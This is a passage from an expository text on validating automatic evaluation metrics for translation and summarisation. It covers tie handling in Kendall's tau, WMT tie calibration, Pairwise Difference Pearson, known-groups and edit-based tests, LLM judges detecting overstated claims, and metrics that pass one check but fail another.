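| Metric | Tau-b | 2010 version | 2014 version | Accuracy | Calibrated accuracy |
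|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 0.270 (4th) | 0.381 (1st) | 0.384 (1st) | 0.325 (11th) | 0.605 (1st) |
| COMET-22 | 0.258 (5th) | 0.366 (2nd) | 0.370 (2nd) | 0.325 (12th) | 0.594 (3rd) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2nd) | −0.459 (16th) | 0.171 (13th) | 0.582 (1st) | 0.582 (4th) |
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 0.322 (1st) | −0.367 (15th) | 0.237 (10th) | 0.567 (3rd) | 0.573 (6th) |
| GEMBA with GPT-3.5 | 0.209 (8th) | −0.344 (14th) | 0.189 (11th) | 0.509 (5th) | 0.545 (15th) |
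| Constant score | 0.000 (17th) | −1.000 (18th) | 0.000 (17th) | 0.534 (4th) | 0.534 (18th) |

The 2010 version is a poor guide to a metric's quality because it penalizes ties so heavily that adding random noise can raise the score of a metric that ties often. For example, breaking MaTESe's ties at random would raise its coefficient from −0.459 to about 0.15, because about half of the broken ties would agree with the human judgements.

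Tau-b has the opposite tendency because a metric's ties make the denominator of tau-b smaller. Suppose the human ties none of 100 pairs, and a metric gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and ties the other 30. Its tau-b is 30/√(70 × 100) = 0.36. If the metric then broke the 30 ties and got 18 of them right, its tau-b would still be 0.36, although the new decisions were better than chance. Its score under the 2014 version would rise from 0.30 to 0.36.

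Gao and colleagues found something similar in real data. As they averaged more GPT-4-Turbo scores for each text, ties became rarer. Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients rose, except those between system averages, but tau-b hardly changed.

Plain accuracy has a different problem, because it can favour a metric that ties every pair. The experts tied 53% of the pairs, so a metric that always gives the same score had an accuracy of 0.534. MetricX ordered about 70% of the unequal pairs correctly, but it almost never ties, so it was wrong about nearly all the pairs that the experts tied and its accuracy was only 0.325.

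### Tie calibration

Deutsch and colleagues' solution is to treat small differences in a metric's scores as ties. Their procedure, tie calibration, finds the threshold that suits each metric best:

1. For every pair of translations of the same segment, calculate the absolute difference between the metric's two scores.
2. Sort the pairs by this difference, from smallest to largest.
3. Set the threshold to zero, so that only exact ties count, and calculate the accuracy.
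4. Raise the threshold to the next difference on the list, count the pairs at that difference as ties, and recalculate the accuracy.
5. Repeat to the end of the list, and keep the threshold with the highest accuracy.

All segments share one threshold. Large datasets have too many pairs to try every difference as the threshold, but using a random 10% of the pairs gives almost the same result.

In an invented example, experts find no errors in translations A, B and C and one major error in D. A metric scores them 0.90, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.75.

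| Threshold | Newly tied pair | Experts' verdict on that pair | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | 3 of 6 |
| 0.04 | A and B | equal | 4 of 6 |
| 0.05 | C and D | C is better | 3 of 6 |
| 0.06 | B and C | equal | 4 of 6 |
| 0.10 | A and C | equal | 5 of 6 |
| 0.11 | B and D | B is better | 4 of 6 |
| 0.15 | A and D | A is better | 3 of 6 |

The best threshold is 0.10, which raises accuracy from 50% to 83%. It correctly identifies three ties but also turns a correct preference for C over D into a tie, so a difference below the threshold may still be a real difference in quality.

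The example also shows that calibrated scores do not form a consistent ordering. At a threshold of 0.10, A ties with C and C ties with D, but A is better than D. This does no harm when researchers only count pairs, but they cannot use the threshold to sort translations into groups of equal quality.

The threshold may not carry over to new data. Deutsch and colleagues chose one for BLEURT-20, a trained metric, on the 2021 data and applied it to the 2022 data, and vice versa. For English to German, the two years' thresholds differed by 0.03 and accuracy changed by about 2%. For Chinese to English, the 2021 threshold was close to zero and did not suit the 2022 data. They suspect the cause is the share of ties in the human judgements, which rose from 23% in 2021 to 41% in 2022.

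Arithmetic supports this explanation. When two scores are very close, the metric's preference may be little better than chance. If humans tie a share q of such pairs, calling every pair a tie is right q of the time, while guessing a winner is right (1 − q)/2 of the time. Calling ties is therefore better only if q is more than a third. Since 23% of pairs were tied overall, few groups of close pairs would have had a share that high.

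Calibration also assumes that a given score difference means the same thing anywhere on a metric's scale. Deutsch and colleagues tried relative differences instead and found little change. But for Chinese-to-English translation, the ties that calibration introduced for MetricX were mostly between high-scoring translations, so the threshold largely served to predict which translations were perfect.

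### Reading a calibrated accuracy

A calibrated accuracy means little without the score of a constant metric. For English to German, the constant metric scored 0.534 and the best metric, MetricX, scored 0.605. For English to Russian, MetricX again came first with almost the same accuracy, 0.606, but the constant metric scored only 0.444. MetricX therefore covered 15% of the distance from the constant metric to perfect accuracy in German and 29% in Russian.

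Human ties set the lower limit on accuracy, so accuracies from datasets with different tie rates are not comparable. A metric can also score only slightly above this limit. On English-to-German data from 2024, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* reports accuracies of 0.542 for the best metric, 0.431 for BLEU, and 0.429 for two sentinel metrics that give every translation of a segment the same score.

Scoring ties and preferences separately is more informative than reporting a single accuracy. For ties, precision is B / (B + M), the share of the metric's ties that are also human ties, and recall is B / (B + H), the share of human ties that the metric finds. For preferences, precision is C / (C + D + H) and recall is C / (C + D + M). Deutsch and colleagues combined precision and recall for each category and found that COMET-22 was better at finding ties than at ordering unequal pairs at almost every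 threshold. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, which matters to a developer choosing between unequal translations.

### Objections and repairs

Calibration chooses each metric's threshold using the same human ratings that are then used to evaluate the metric. Deutsch and colleagues defend this as a way to treat all metrics equally, and compare it to speech translation, where researchers have used the test set to find the best way to split a transcript into sentences. However, the 2% change in BLEURT-20's accuracy is about 0.011, which is also the gap between first and third place in the English-to-German ranking. Choosing thresholds on other data could therefore change the order of metrics with similar accuracy.

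Calibration also helps some metrics more than others. Perrella and colleagues concluded that WMT's way of evaluating metrics favours those with continuous scores and those trained to imitate human ratings. Calibration is a plausible cause of the first bias, because it can add ties but never break them. It can give a continuous metric almost any tie rate that suits the test data. MaTESe already tied on 72% of English-to-German pairs, while the experts tied on 53%, and no threshold could reduce MaTESe's rate. Calibration raised MetricX's accuracy by 0.280 and GEMBA's with GPT-4 by 0.006, and left MaTESe's unchanged. Most of MetricX's gain is the correction that calibration was designed to make, so these figures don't show how much of the gain is unfair.

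Choosing the threshold on separate data would remove the advantage of seeing the test ratings. But it would penalise continuous metrics whenever the two datasets had different tie rates, as the Chinese-to-English data did. It also wouldn't let coarse metrics break their ties.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, which Deutsch co-wrote in 2025, also criticizes accuracy for ignoring the size of a difference. It proposes Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which needs no threshold. For each pair of translations of the same segment, PDP takes the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores, in both directions. It then pools these differences across all segments and calculates one Pearson correlation.

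Suppose experts give three translations scores of 0, −1 and −15, where lower scores mean more serious errors. One metric gives −1, 0 and −15, and another gives 0, −15 and −1. Both have an accuracy of 0.67 because each orders two of the three pairs correctly. But the first metric, with a PDP of 0.99, only reverses the order of a perfect translation and a nearly perfect one. The second reverses a nearly perfect translation and a very bad one, and its PDP is −0.39.

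To see which errors each statistic emphasises, the study built artificial metrics that each detected one type of error perfectly and missed all others. A metric's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often its type of error occurred (rank correlation 0.66) than with how serious the experts considered it (0.30). For PDP, the correlations were 0.40 with frequency and 0.74 with seriousness. This may explain why the translation-only sentinel ranked ten places higher under accuracy than under PDP.

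A comparison with repeated human ratings also favours PDP. For English to German in 2023, WMT had two additional rounds of expert annotation. These rounds ranked first and second under PDP when scored as if they were metrics, but fifth and eighth under calibrated accuracy. If experts judge translations better than metrics do, the lower ranks are a fault in calibrated accuracy. One likely reason is that a second expert who notices one more minor error turns a tie into a preference, which calibrated accuracy counts as completely wrong.

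A single extreme score can distort PDP much more than it can distort accuracy. PDP also rewards metrics whose score differences are proportional to human ones, but this proportionality is unnecessary if the metric only has to choose the better text.

### Current practice

In 2025, WMT still used calibrated accuracy for single segments, together with soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems. The choice of statistics affects how developers build metrics as well as how they rank them. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* reports that Google used both statistics to decide which version of its model to keep during training.

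The 2025 results were unexpected. Lavie and colleagues report that YiSi-1, an embedding metric, had the highest average accuracy on single segments across 14 language pairs (0.558), just ahead of chrF (0.554), which counts shared character sequences. GPT-4.1 scored 0.489 and Claude 4 only 0.352, although these two judges were among the best at ranking systems. Lavie and colleagues suggest that the difficult source texts, longer segments and wider range of languages may have contributed, and call for further analysis.

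Ties are another possible explanation. The source-only sentinel, which ties every pair, scored 0.193, so human raters must have tied about 19% of pairs. Random decimal scores would order half of the remaining 81% correctly and reach about 0.40. Claude 4, DeepSeek V3 and Command A all scored below 0.40 but ranked systems well. They are unlikely to order single translations worse than chance, so they probably gave too many equal scores. Breaking their ties at random and recalculating the accuracy would test this.

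Several changes could explain why human ties were much rarer than in 2022. For most language pairs, raters scored each translation from 0 to 100 instead of only marking errors. The segments were longer, which leaves more room for differences. The organisers also limited the ratings to the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently.

WMT (2026) plans to rank metrics by their correlations with human scores for both segments and systems, but does not name the correlation statistic. Raters again use a scale from 0 to 100, this time with three translations on screen at once. For entrants that mark errors instead of giving scores, WMT computes a score by subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. One major error gives the same score as four minor ones, 90, so these entrants are likely to tie more often than those that predict a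 score directly.

WMT also added a task in 2026 that asks directly whether a translation is free of errors. Because this is a judgement about one translation, it avoids the inconsistent orderings that calibration can produce. The statistic is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ps - qr}{\sqrt{(p+q)(p+r)(s+q)(s+r)}}$$

where p is the number of error-free translations correctly labelled as such, s the number of faulty ones correctly labelled, q the number of faulty ones labelled error-free, and r the number of error-free ones labelled faulty. Suppose 60 of 100 translations are error-free, and a metric recognises 50 of them but also passes 20 of the 40 faulty ones. It is right 70% of the time and its coefficient is 0.36. Labelling everything error-free would be right 60% of the time, but the coefficient would be zero by the usual convention. Unlike pairwise accuracy,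 this statistic gives a constant answer no credit.

*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) tested whether metrics could identify translations that experts had marked as error-free, and found that the metrics often overestimated or underestimated quality. The human labels also depend on a cut-off, and WMT warns participants not to apply its cut-off to scores from other sources without checking it.

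Other competitions have kept the older statistic. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* (2026), for example, uses tau-b for single segments. A metric could still benefit from tying on hard segments unless the organisers compare all metrics on the same segments.

### When human ties are unreliable

Rewarding a metric for matching human ties makes sense only if those ties reflect equal quality. Deutsch and colleagues trust the MQM ties because professional translators marked specific errors. But some of these ties result from how the error points are added up. Dividing each total by the length of the translation, as some researchers do, reduced the tie rate for English to Russian from 44% to 37%. Deutsch and colleagues' conclusions hardly changed, since error-free translations still tied.

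Gao and colleagues caution that ties on a 1 to 5 scale may be less reliable. If a rater's opinions of three summaries are 2.6, 3.4 and 3.6, the rater will score them 3, 3 and 4. The first two summaries tie even though they differ by 0.8, while the last two get different scores even though they differ by only 0.2. Averaging over raters helps, but three raters can still produce only 13 different averages on this scale. A summary that all three rate 3 also ties with one that they rate 1, 3 and 5, although they disagree widely about the second.

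Tied human scores are weaker evidence that two texts are equally good when each text has only one rater, or when most scores are at the top of the scale, as with fluency in SummEval. One way to check is to show the tied texts side by side to other raters and ask which is better. If they mostly pick the same text, the scale was too coarse to record the difference.

Pairwise accuracy would then penalise a metric for detecting differences that the human rating scale was too coarse to record. The 2014 version of Kendall's coefficient is safer because it leaves out human ties and gives half credit for the metric's own. When WMT relied on less dependable crowd ratings, it sometimes went further and used only pairs with a large difference in human scores. The disadvantage of both approaches is that a metric gets no credit for giving equal scores to texts that really are equally good.

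## Tests on texts and systems of known quality

Human ratings may be a poor standard when raters disagree or use too coarse a scale. A known-groups test instead uses texts or systems that the tester already has good reason to rank in a particular order of quality, and checks whether the metric ranks them the same way. Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety example included such a test, in which the average scores of four diagnostic groups fell in a sensible order.

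The tester writes down the expected order before scoring anything, then scores every text without including version labels in the metric's input. The result is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the expected order. Random guessing would get 50% right on average, and would get 15 or more of 20 pairs right only about 2% of the time. The tester should report ties separately, because counting them as failures can push a coarse metric's result far below 50%.

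| How to fix the order | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Damage a text in one respect | Shuffle a summary's sentences | The edit harms the intended quality and leaves the others alone |
| Degrade a system by steps | Replace more and more of an agent's actions with random ones, as Diaz did | Each step makes the outputs worse in the respect being measured |
| Use pairs of systems that experts clearly separate | Keep only pairs with a significant difference in human ratings | The experts judged the right quality |

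Any of these assumptions can fail. Shuffling does little harm to a summary that lists unrelated facts, since one order is about as good as another. Experts who rate coherence may let relevance influence their scores, as the SummEval experts perhaps did, and a large sample of those scores would make the wrong ranking look certain.

### Edits that should and should not change the score

Edits can test convergent and discriminant validity together. A coherence score should fall when an edit damages coherence and stay the same when an edit changes something else. Correlations across natural texts are harder to interpret because good summarisers tend to be both fluent and coherent, whereas an edit changes one quality at a time. Hu and colleagues used edits of this kind, and GPT-3.5 failed the discriminant part of the test because it lowered its coherence scores for spelling mistakes.

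Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, turned the two requirements into formulas. Their system builds a metric for a new task from fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback, by combining existing metrics with newly written LLM-judge criteria. To test the result, they had a language model devise ways to make outputs worse. They also made versions of equal quality with a fixed set of changes, such as rephrasing and synonyms. For N texts,

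$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[s_i^{\text{worse}} < s_i^{\text{orig}}\big] \qquad\qquad \text{stability} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|s_i^{\text{orig}} - s_i^{\text{same}}\big|$$

where the three scores are those of the original, the damaged version and the version of equal quality, all on a common scale. An invented metric scores four summaries:

| Summary | Original | Damaged | Reworded | Fall after damage | Change after rewording |
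|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The damaged version scores lower in three of the four pairs, so sensitivity is 0.75. The average change after rewording is 0.05, so stability is 0.95.

Stability depends on how widely the scores are spread, so a value of 0.95 is not enough to show that the metric is good. Dividing every score by 10 would raise stability to 0.995 and leave sensitivity at 0.75, without changing the information in the scores. Comparing the last two columns avoids this problem. Damage lowered the score by more than rewording changed it only for summaries 1 and 3, so the metric distinguished damage from rewording in half the cases.

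Ryan and colleagues report that, on three datasets of simplified sentences, chat replies and travel plans, their metrics detected 81.0% to 97.8% of the damage and were more stable than a random baseline. The metrics agreed much less with human ratings on the same tasks. With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, the Kendall correlations were between 0.32 and 0.37, which means ordering about two-thirds of pairs correctly if there are no ties. With GPT-4o-mini, the correlation for travel plans was −0.03.

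Some of this difference is expected, because a damaged text differs from its original only in the damage, while two natural outputs differ in many ways at once, and human ratings contain noise. But a developer who saw only the sensitivity figures would trust these metrics far too much.

### A judge should know what changed

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, in which LLM judges looked for overstated scientific claims, was a more careful version of this test. Suppose the evidence supports the claim "The drug may reduce pain in adults with arthritis". There are two ways to overstate it:

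- A scope edit makes the claim cover more cases, as in "The drug may reduce pain in adults".
- A strength edit makes the claim more definite, as in "The drug reduces pain in adults with arthritis".

The study used four types of scope edit, three types of strength edit and five types of control edit, the last meant to leave the claim's reach unchanged. One family of language models wrote the edits, a second checked them, and the judges came from neither. Three human annotators read all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and decided whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. A majority confirmed 246 of the 288 intended overstatements. Without this check, judges would have been marked wrong for finding no overstatement in the other 42 pairs, even though the majority of annotators had not confirmed one either.

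Chen and colleagues describe each judge by two numbers. Invariance is the share of control edits after which the judge keeps its verdict, and sensitivity is the share of overstatements after which it changes its verdict. A judge that always gives the same answer has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Averaging the two numbers would hide this difference, because both of these useless judges would score 0.5.

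The two numbers also depend on how large a difference in scores counts as a change of verdict. Chen and colleagues therefore asked for graded scores and set the cut-off themselves, choosing one for each judge that kept invariance at 0.90 or higher:

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity to scope | Sensitivity to strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
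| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges responded to overstatements far more often than to control edits, but they missed most of the overstatements. Most of the judges are small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. The matching is also only approximate. GLM-4.7 Flash and Llama 4 Scout had the highest invariance and the lowest sensitivity, and a looser cut-off might have raised their sensitivity. GLM-4.7 Flash's grades were so coarse that they allowed only two distinct cut-offs.

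Comparing scope with strength avoids this problem, because each judge used the same cut-off for both. The average gap was 0.121 (interval 0.052 to 0.189), and it had the same sign for all seven judges, though it was only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. Unclear items don't seem to explain the gap, since it was 0.125 on the pairs where all three annotators agreed. The strength edits weren't smaller either, as the median change in length was about 5% for both kinds.

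It is less certain that the gap would hold for other types of edit. Among strength edits, the judges detected 21.0% of removed hedges but 37.9% of removed conditions. Detection of the four types of scope edit ranged from 29.9% to 44.5%. There are 35 ways to choose three of the seven edit types, and in 3 of them the chosen types are at least this much harder to detect than the other four. The interval above does not include this uncertainty because it comes from resampling claims, not types of edit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a different grouping of the seven types explains the results slightly better.

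They also state in the abstract that asking for accuracy pushes scope and strength in opposite directions, but say in the results section that they did not measure this.

### Labels that surface features can predict

If judges miss so many overstatements, it may seem odd that earlier validation studies did not notice. Chen and colleagues suggest that the labels in those studies were too easy to match. They trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words, and tested how often these could pick the preferred reply in a pair. They examined five public datasets, but one of them, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single replies, so the range of 55% to 67% given earlier comes from four:

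| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels reproduced from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Fixed when the pair was built | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | Fixed when the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Fixed when the pair was built | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

A judge's agreement with such labels is better evidence of its quality the further it exceeds the agreement that surface features alone achieve. Suppose people agree with a dataset's labels on 80% of pairs, and a judge agrees on 70%. If surface features alone reproduce 55% of the labels, the judge is 15 points above them and 10 points below people. If they reproduce 67%, the judge is only 3 points above them. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the difference between human agreement and the best surface predictor, which shows how far a judge can exceed that predictor before it reaches human agreement.

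These results don't show that judges rely on surface features. The predictors learned from each dataset's own labels, which an LLM judge normally has not seen. In the two cases where Chen and colleagues could train on one dataset and test on another, agreement beyond chance was only 0.157 and 0.109 (1 is perfect), so much of what the predictors learned was specific to one dataset. Surface features can also be related to quality, as length often is.

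A metric can pass a known-groups test by measuring only a surface feature such as length. If every damaged summary is shorter than its original, a program that counts words will get a perfect score. In one set of pairs labeled by how the texts were generated, surface features reproduced 99.6% of the labels. Anyone who builds a set of damaged texts should therefore check how well surface features predict the labels before using it to test a metric. RM-Bench reduces the problem by including each reply in three styles, so that style varies independently of which reply is better.

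### Damaging one part of a system

Whole systems allow a similar test. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) studied systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer based on them. On 500 questions, Guo made retrieval worse by replacing the top document, and made the writing worse by replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama-3-8B. The table shows the average scores of two metrics. RAGAS faithfulness is meant to assess whether the answer follows from the documents, and ARES context relevance is meant to assess the documents themselves.

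| Metric | Nothing damaged | Weaker writer | Worse retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS faithfulness | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ARES context relevance | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Both metrics pass a simple known-groups test, since the undamaged system scores highest and the doubly damaged one lowest. But faithfulness fell slightly more when retrieval got worse than when the writer did. A developer therefore can't tell from a low faithfulness score which part to repair, whereas a low context relevance score is a clear sign of a retrieval problem.

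Guo treats the faithfulness result as a failure of discriminant validity. But a model that receives a poor document may fill the gaps from memory, which makes its answer less faithful to the document. In that case the faithfulness score should fall, because damaging the retrieval also damaged the writing. People could settle this by checking a sample of the answers.

### Telling levels of quality apart

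Researchers can also form groups from existing human ratings. Ni’mah, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis*, sorted outputs into low, moderate and high quality, meaning ratings below, at and above 3. They then measured how far apart each metric's scores were for two groups, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

$$D = \max_{s}\,\big|P_1(s) - P_2(s)\big|$$

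where P₁(s) and P₂(s) are the shares of each group with scores of s or less. If 70% of the low-quality summaries score 0.5 or less and only 40% of the high-quality ones do, the distance is at least 0.30. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and groups that do not overlap have a distance of 1.

UniEval, a metric trained to score several qualities, reached 0.579 on a version of the SummEval data. BERTScore, which its designers had not tuned to human criteria, was nearly as high at 0.557. On Newsroom, another summarisation dataset, BERTScore and BLEU separated the levels better than UniEval.

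Ni'mah and colleagues also compared systems and concluded that automatic metrics can be more discriminating than people. For a pair of summarisation systems with similar human ratings, the distance was 0.269 for UniEval's scores and 0.145 for the human ratings. This result concerns discriminative power, not validity, because the distance ignores which system scores higher. If people barely separate two systems, the right order is uncertain, and a metric that separates them more sharply may be responding to something irrelevant.

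A metric can separate systems well without measuring their quality, as two examples from Ni'mah and colleagues show. They found that BLEU separated the Newsroom systems well because some copied sentences from the article and others wrote new ones. Raters happened to score the copying systems higher (3.85 against 2.5), so BLEU got the order right on this dataset, but it might not on one where the other systems write better. In another task, writing about a given topic, perplexity separated low from high quality more sharply than any other metric, but its order didn't match people's judgments.

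Ni'mah and colleagues did not test edited texts, which they named as a limitation. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) did so in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*. They had language models rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (level 0) to severe invention (level 5). A good metric's scores should fall as the level rises. They ranked seven metrics, each in several settings, by how well they recovered the levels, then correlated this ranking with the one from human ratings. A high correlation means that artificial damage could replace human ratings for choosing a metric.

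The results varied widely by task:

| Task | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian topics | 0.58 to 0.96 |
| Summarisation | 0.04 to 0.83 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.28 to 0.49 |

Each range covers different models and prompts used to damage the texts. Eigler and colleagues conclude that the method is a reliable substitute for human judgement, but their figures support this only for some question answering. In summarisation, the result depended heavily on which model had damaged the texts. The high figures for Czech to Ukrainian are partly an artefact. The standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters, so its scores were useless on both kinds of data, which made the two rankings agree.

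The levels also rest on the assumption that the model did what it was told. A model may make level 3 worse than level 4, especially in a language it handles poorly. A small human check like the one by Chen and colleagues would show how often this happens.

### Artificial errors and real ones

The figures for English to Czech may be low because systems have translated this pair well for years, so their real outputs differ only slightly. The artificial texts vary much more, and some contain severe inventions. A metric that detects invented facts well can still be poor at choosing between two decent translations.

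Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, review tests for detecting hallucination, meaning generated text that its source or the facts do not support. They warn that errors inserted by a program or a model may carry traces of how they were made. A detector can learn those traces, so one that finds inserted errors may not find the errors that systems make by themselves. The review does not measure the size of this effect. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) made a direct comparison in mathematics and found a substantial gap between how well LLM judges assessed real students' reasoning and how well they assessed synthetic answers.

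A compromise is to make a model likely to produce real errors instead of writing them. For example, Belikova and Rykov describe a dataset built by withholding the information a model needed to answer a question, so that the model produced its own unsupported claims. The model may still answer correctly, however, so the quality ranking of the outputs is no longer certain in advance. The outputs must then be checked by people or against a reliable answer key to confirm which are wrong.

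Edits can also change more than intended. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, it often inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. In a first batch of 46 edits meant to change only length, annotators judged that 67.4% had changed how far the claim went. Better instructions did not solve the problem, but a program that rejected edits containing phrases from a fixed list cut the share to 10.9%.

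Even then, the annotators disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes a claim. Chen and colleagues had decided beforehand to drop any type of edit with agreement below 0.75, so they dropped both types that changed length. This was the right decision, but the average invariance of 0.945 therefore covers only changes to format, register and word order, and not length, the surface feature that has caused the most trouble for metrics.

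These objections cast more doubt on a passed test than on a failed one. Crude damage is easy to detect, so if people can see that the sentences in ordinary news summaries have been shuffled, a coherence metric that misses the shuffling has a serious problem. A metric that detects it may still miss the subtler faults in a good summariser's output.

### From large gaps to small ones

Testing a metric on pairs of systems that experts judge to differ in quality requires no artificial errors, and it also shows how much the size of the difference matters. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), the largest study of this kind, used 2.3 million human ratings of translations from 4,380 systems at Microsoft. Paid bilingual annotators scored each translated sentence from 0 to 100 against the source, without seeing a reference translation. The systems in each comparison translated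 the same sentences, typically about 500, so the researchers could test each pair with Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which uses the differences between ratings of the same sentence.

The table gives pairwise accuracy on the study's 3,344 pairs, grouped by how clearly the annotators separated the two systems. The last row follows from the published totals.

| Human difference | Pairs | COMET right | BLEU right |
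|---|---|---|---|
| Significant at 0.001 | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| Significant at 0.05 but not at 0.001 | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| Not significant at 0.05 | 1,627 | about 70% | about 60% |

On the clearest pairs, BLEU looks almost as good as COMET. On the middle group, where the annotators still found a significant difference, BLEU was wrong about a quarter of the time and COMET about a tenth. A known-groups test that used only the clearest pairs would have hidden most of the difference between the two metrics. The last row is harder to interpret because the human ranking within those pairs is partly due to chance, so even a perfect metric would sometimes differ from it.

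These figures come from older metrics and systems, but the pattern has recurred with LLM judges. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic rankings of language models with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. Popular automatic rankings correlated at around 0.95 with the Arena's. The researchers then recalculated Kendall's coefficient using only pairs of models whose Arena ratings were similar but had 95% intervals that did not overlap, so that each pair was close in quality but still had a known order. Agreement fell sharply on these pairs.

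*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites evidence that LLM judgements used to evaluate search engines can agree well overall with a human ranking of the systems but still fail to identify the best ones reliably.

A tester can also vary the size of the edit by swapping two neighbouring sentences in a summary, then moving one sentence a longer distance, then shuffling all the sentences. The tester reports the metric's accuracy at each step. People should first read the mildest versions, because if no reader notices a swap, the edited summary isn't known to be worse than the original.

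## Reading the checks together when they disagree

Four deliberately bad "coherence metrics" show how misleading a single check can be. The first gives every summary the same score, the second gives it a random number, the third uses its word count, and the fourth uses its topic similarity, meaning how close its embedding is to the article's. The table shows roughly what to expect from each. The last three rows are known-groups tests and show the share of pairs in which the original scores higher than a damaged copy.

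| Check | Same score | Random number | Word count | Topic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with coherence ratings | Undefined | About 0 | Depends on the systems | Often positive |
| Correlation with other qualities | Undefined | About 0 | Often higher than with coherence | Highest with relevance |
| Tie rate | 100% | 0% | About 2% | About 0% |
| System pairs separated | None | About 5% before correction | Most, if typical lengths differ | Many, if some systems drift off topic |
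| Copy with its sentences shuffled | Always tied | 50% | Always tied | About 50% |
| Copy with a sentence missing | Always tied | 50% | 100% | Above 50% |
| Copy with a sentence from another article | Always tied | 50% | About 50% | Nearly 100% |

The random number has an ideal tie rate, and its low correlations with fluency and relevance look like discriminant validity. The word count can separate most systems and always changes when a sentence is removed. Topic similarity will correlate with coherence ratings if the systems that stay on topic also write more coherently. The constant score never changes after a harmless edit, and Deutsch and colleagues found that it ranked fourth of 18 metrics by plain accuracy with ties.

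Whether the word count passes the agreement check depends on the data. In the SummEval results of Fabbri and colleagues, summary length had a system-level Kendall correlation of −0.03 with coherence but 0.43 with consistency, so either the agreement check or the discriminant validity check would have exposed it. It could have passed the agreement check on data where the better systems wrote longer summaries.

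### Metrics that pass one check and fail another

*How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?* (Steen and Markert, 2022) shows that bad metrics can agree well with expert ratings. Across the 17 SummEval systems, the number of capital letters in a summary had a Kendall correlation of 0.42 with expert coherence ratings, although only three of the systems produced capital letters. A metric that gave 1 to the five systems built on pretrained transformers and 0 to the rest reached 0.58. The best automatic metric in the original SummEval results reached only 0.40. Ties account for part of this, since adding a little noise to break them lowered the correlation for capital letters to 0.23 and the correlation for pretrained transformers to 0.37.

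The remedy is to compare summaries written by the same system, so that a metric can't benefit from detecting a feature that all of the system's outputs share. With the noise added, both bad metrics fell to about 0 on this comparison. The experts' agreement was much higher, at 0.75 for the least consistent of the three. A metric could still benefit from recognising which articles are easy to summarise, so the within-article correlation is also needed.

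The table compares five real metrics on these correlations and on a shuffling test with 1,000 human-written summaries:

| Metric | Correlation across systems | Correlation within a system | Original scored above shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRUEN | 0.72 | 0.18 | 50.4% |
| BARTScore | 0.72 | 0.17 | 89.6% |
| Graph-based model | 0.37 | 0.08 | 83.8% |
| Unified model | 0.13 | 0.04 | 80.3% |
| Coherence classifier | 0.62 | 0.26 | 92.9% |

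GRUEN agrees well with the ratings across systems but does no better than chance on shuffled summaries. It adds scores for grammar, repetition and the similarity of neighbouring sentences. The grammar and repetition scores alone give a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, and neither depends on sentence order. GRUEN therefore seems to track other qualities that good summarisers also have.

The graph-based and unified models have the opposite problem, in that they detect most shuffling but agree poorly with the ratings. They were trained only to compare each text with shuffled copies of itself, which have the same words and length, so nothing in training made their scores comparable between different texts. When Steen and Markert paired original summaries with shuffled versions of other summaries, the graph-based model tended to score the longer text higher, even when it was the shuffled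 one. The coherence classifier, which was trained to label single texts as shuffled or intact, handled differences in length well. A different training method may therefore fix this failure, whereas GRUEN needs a component that responds to order.

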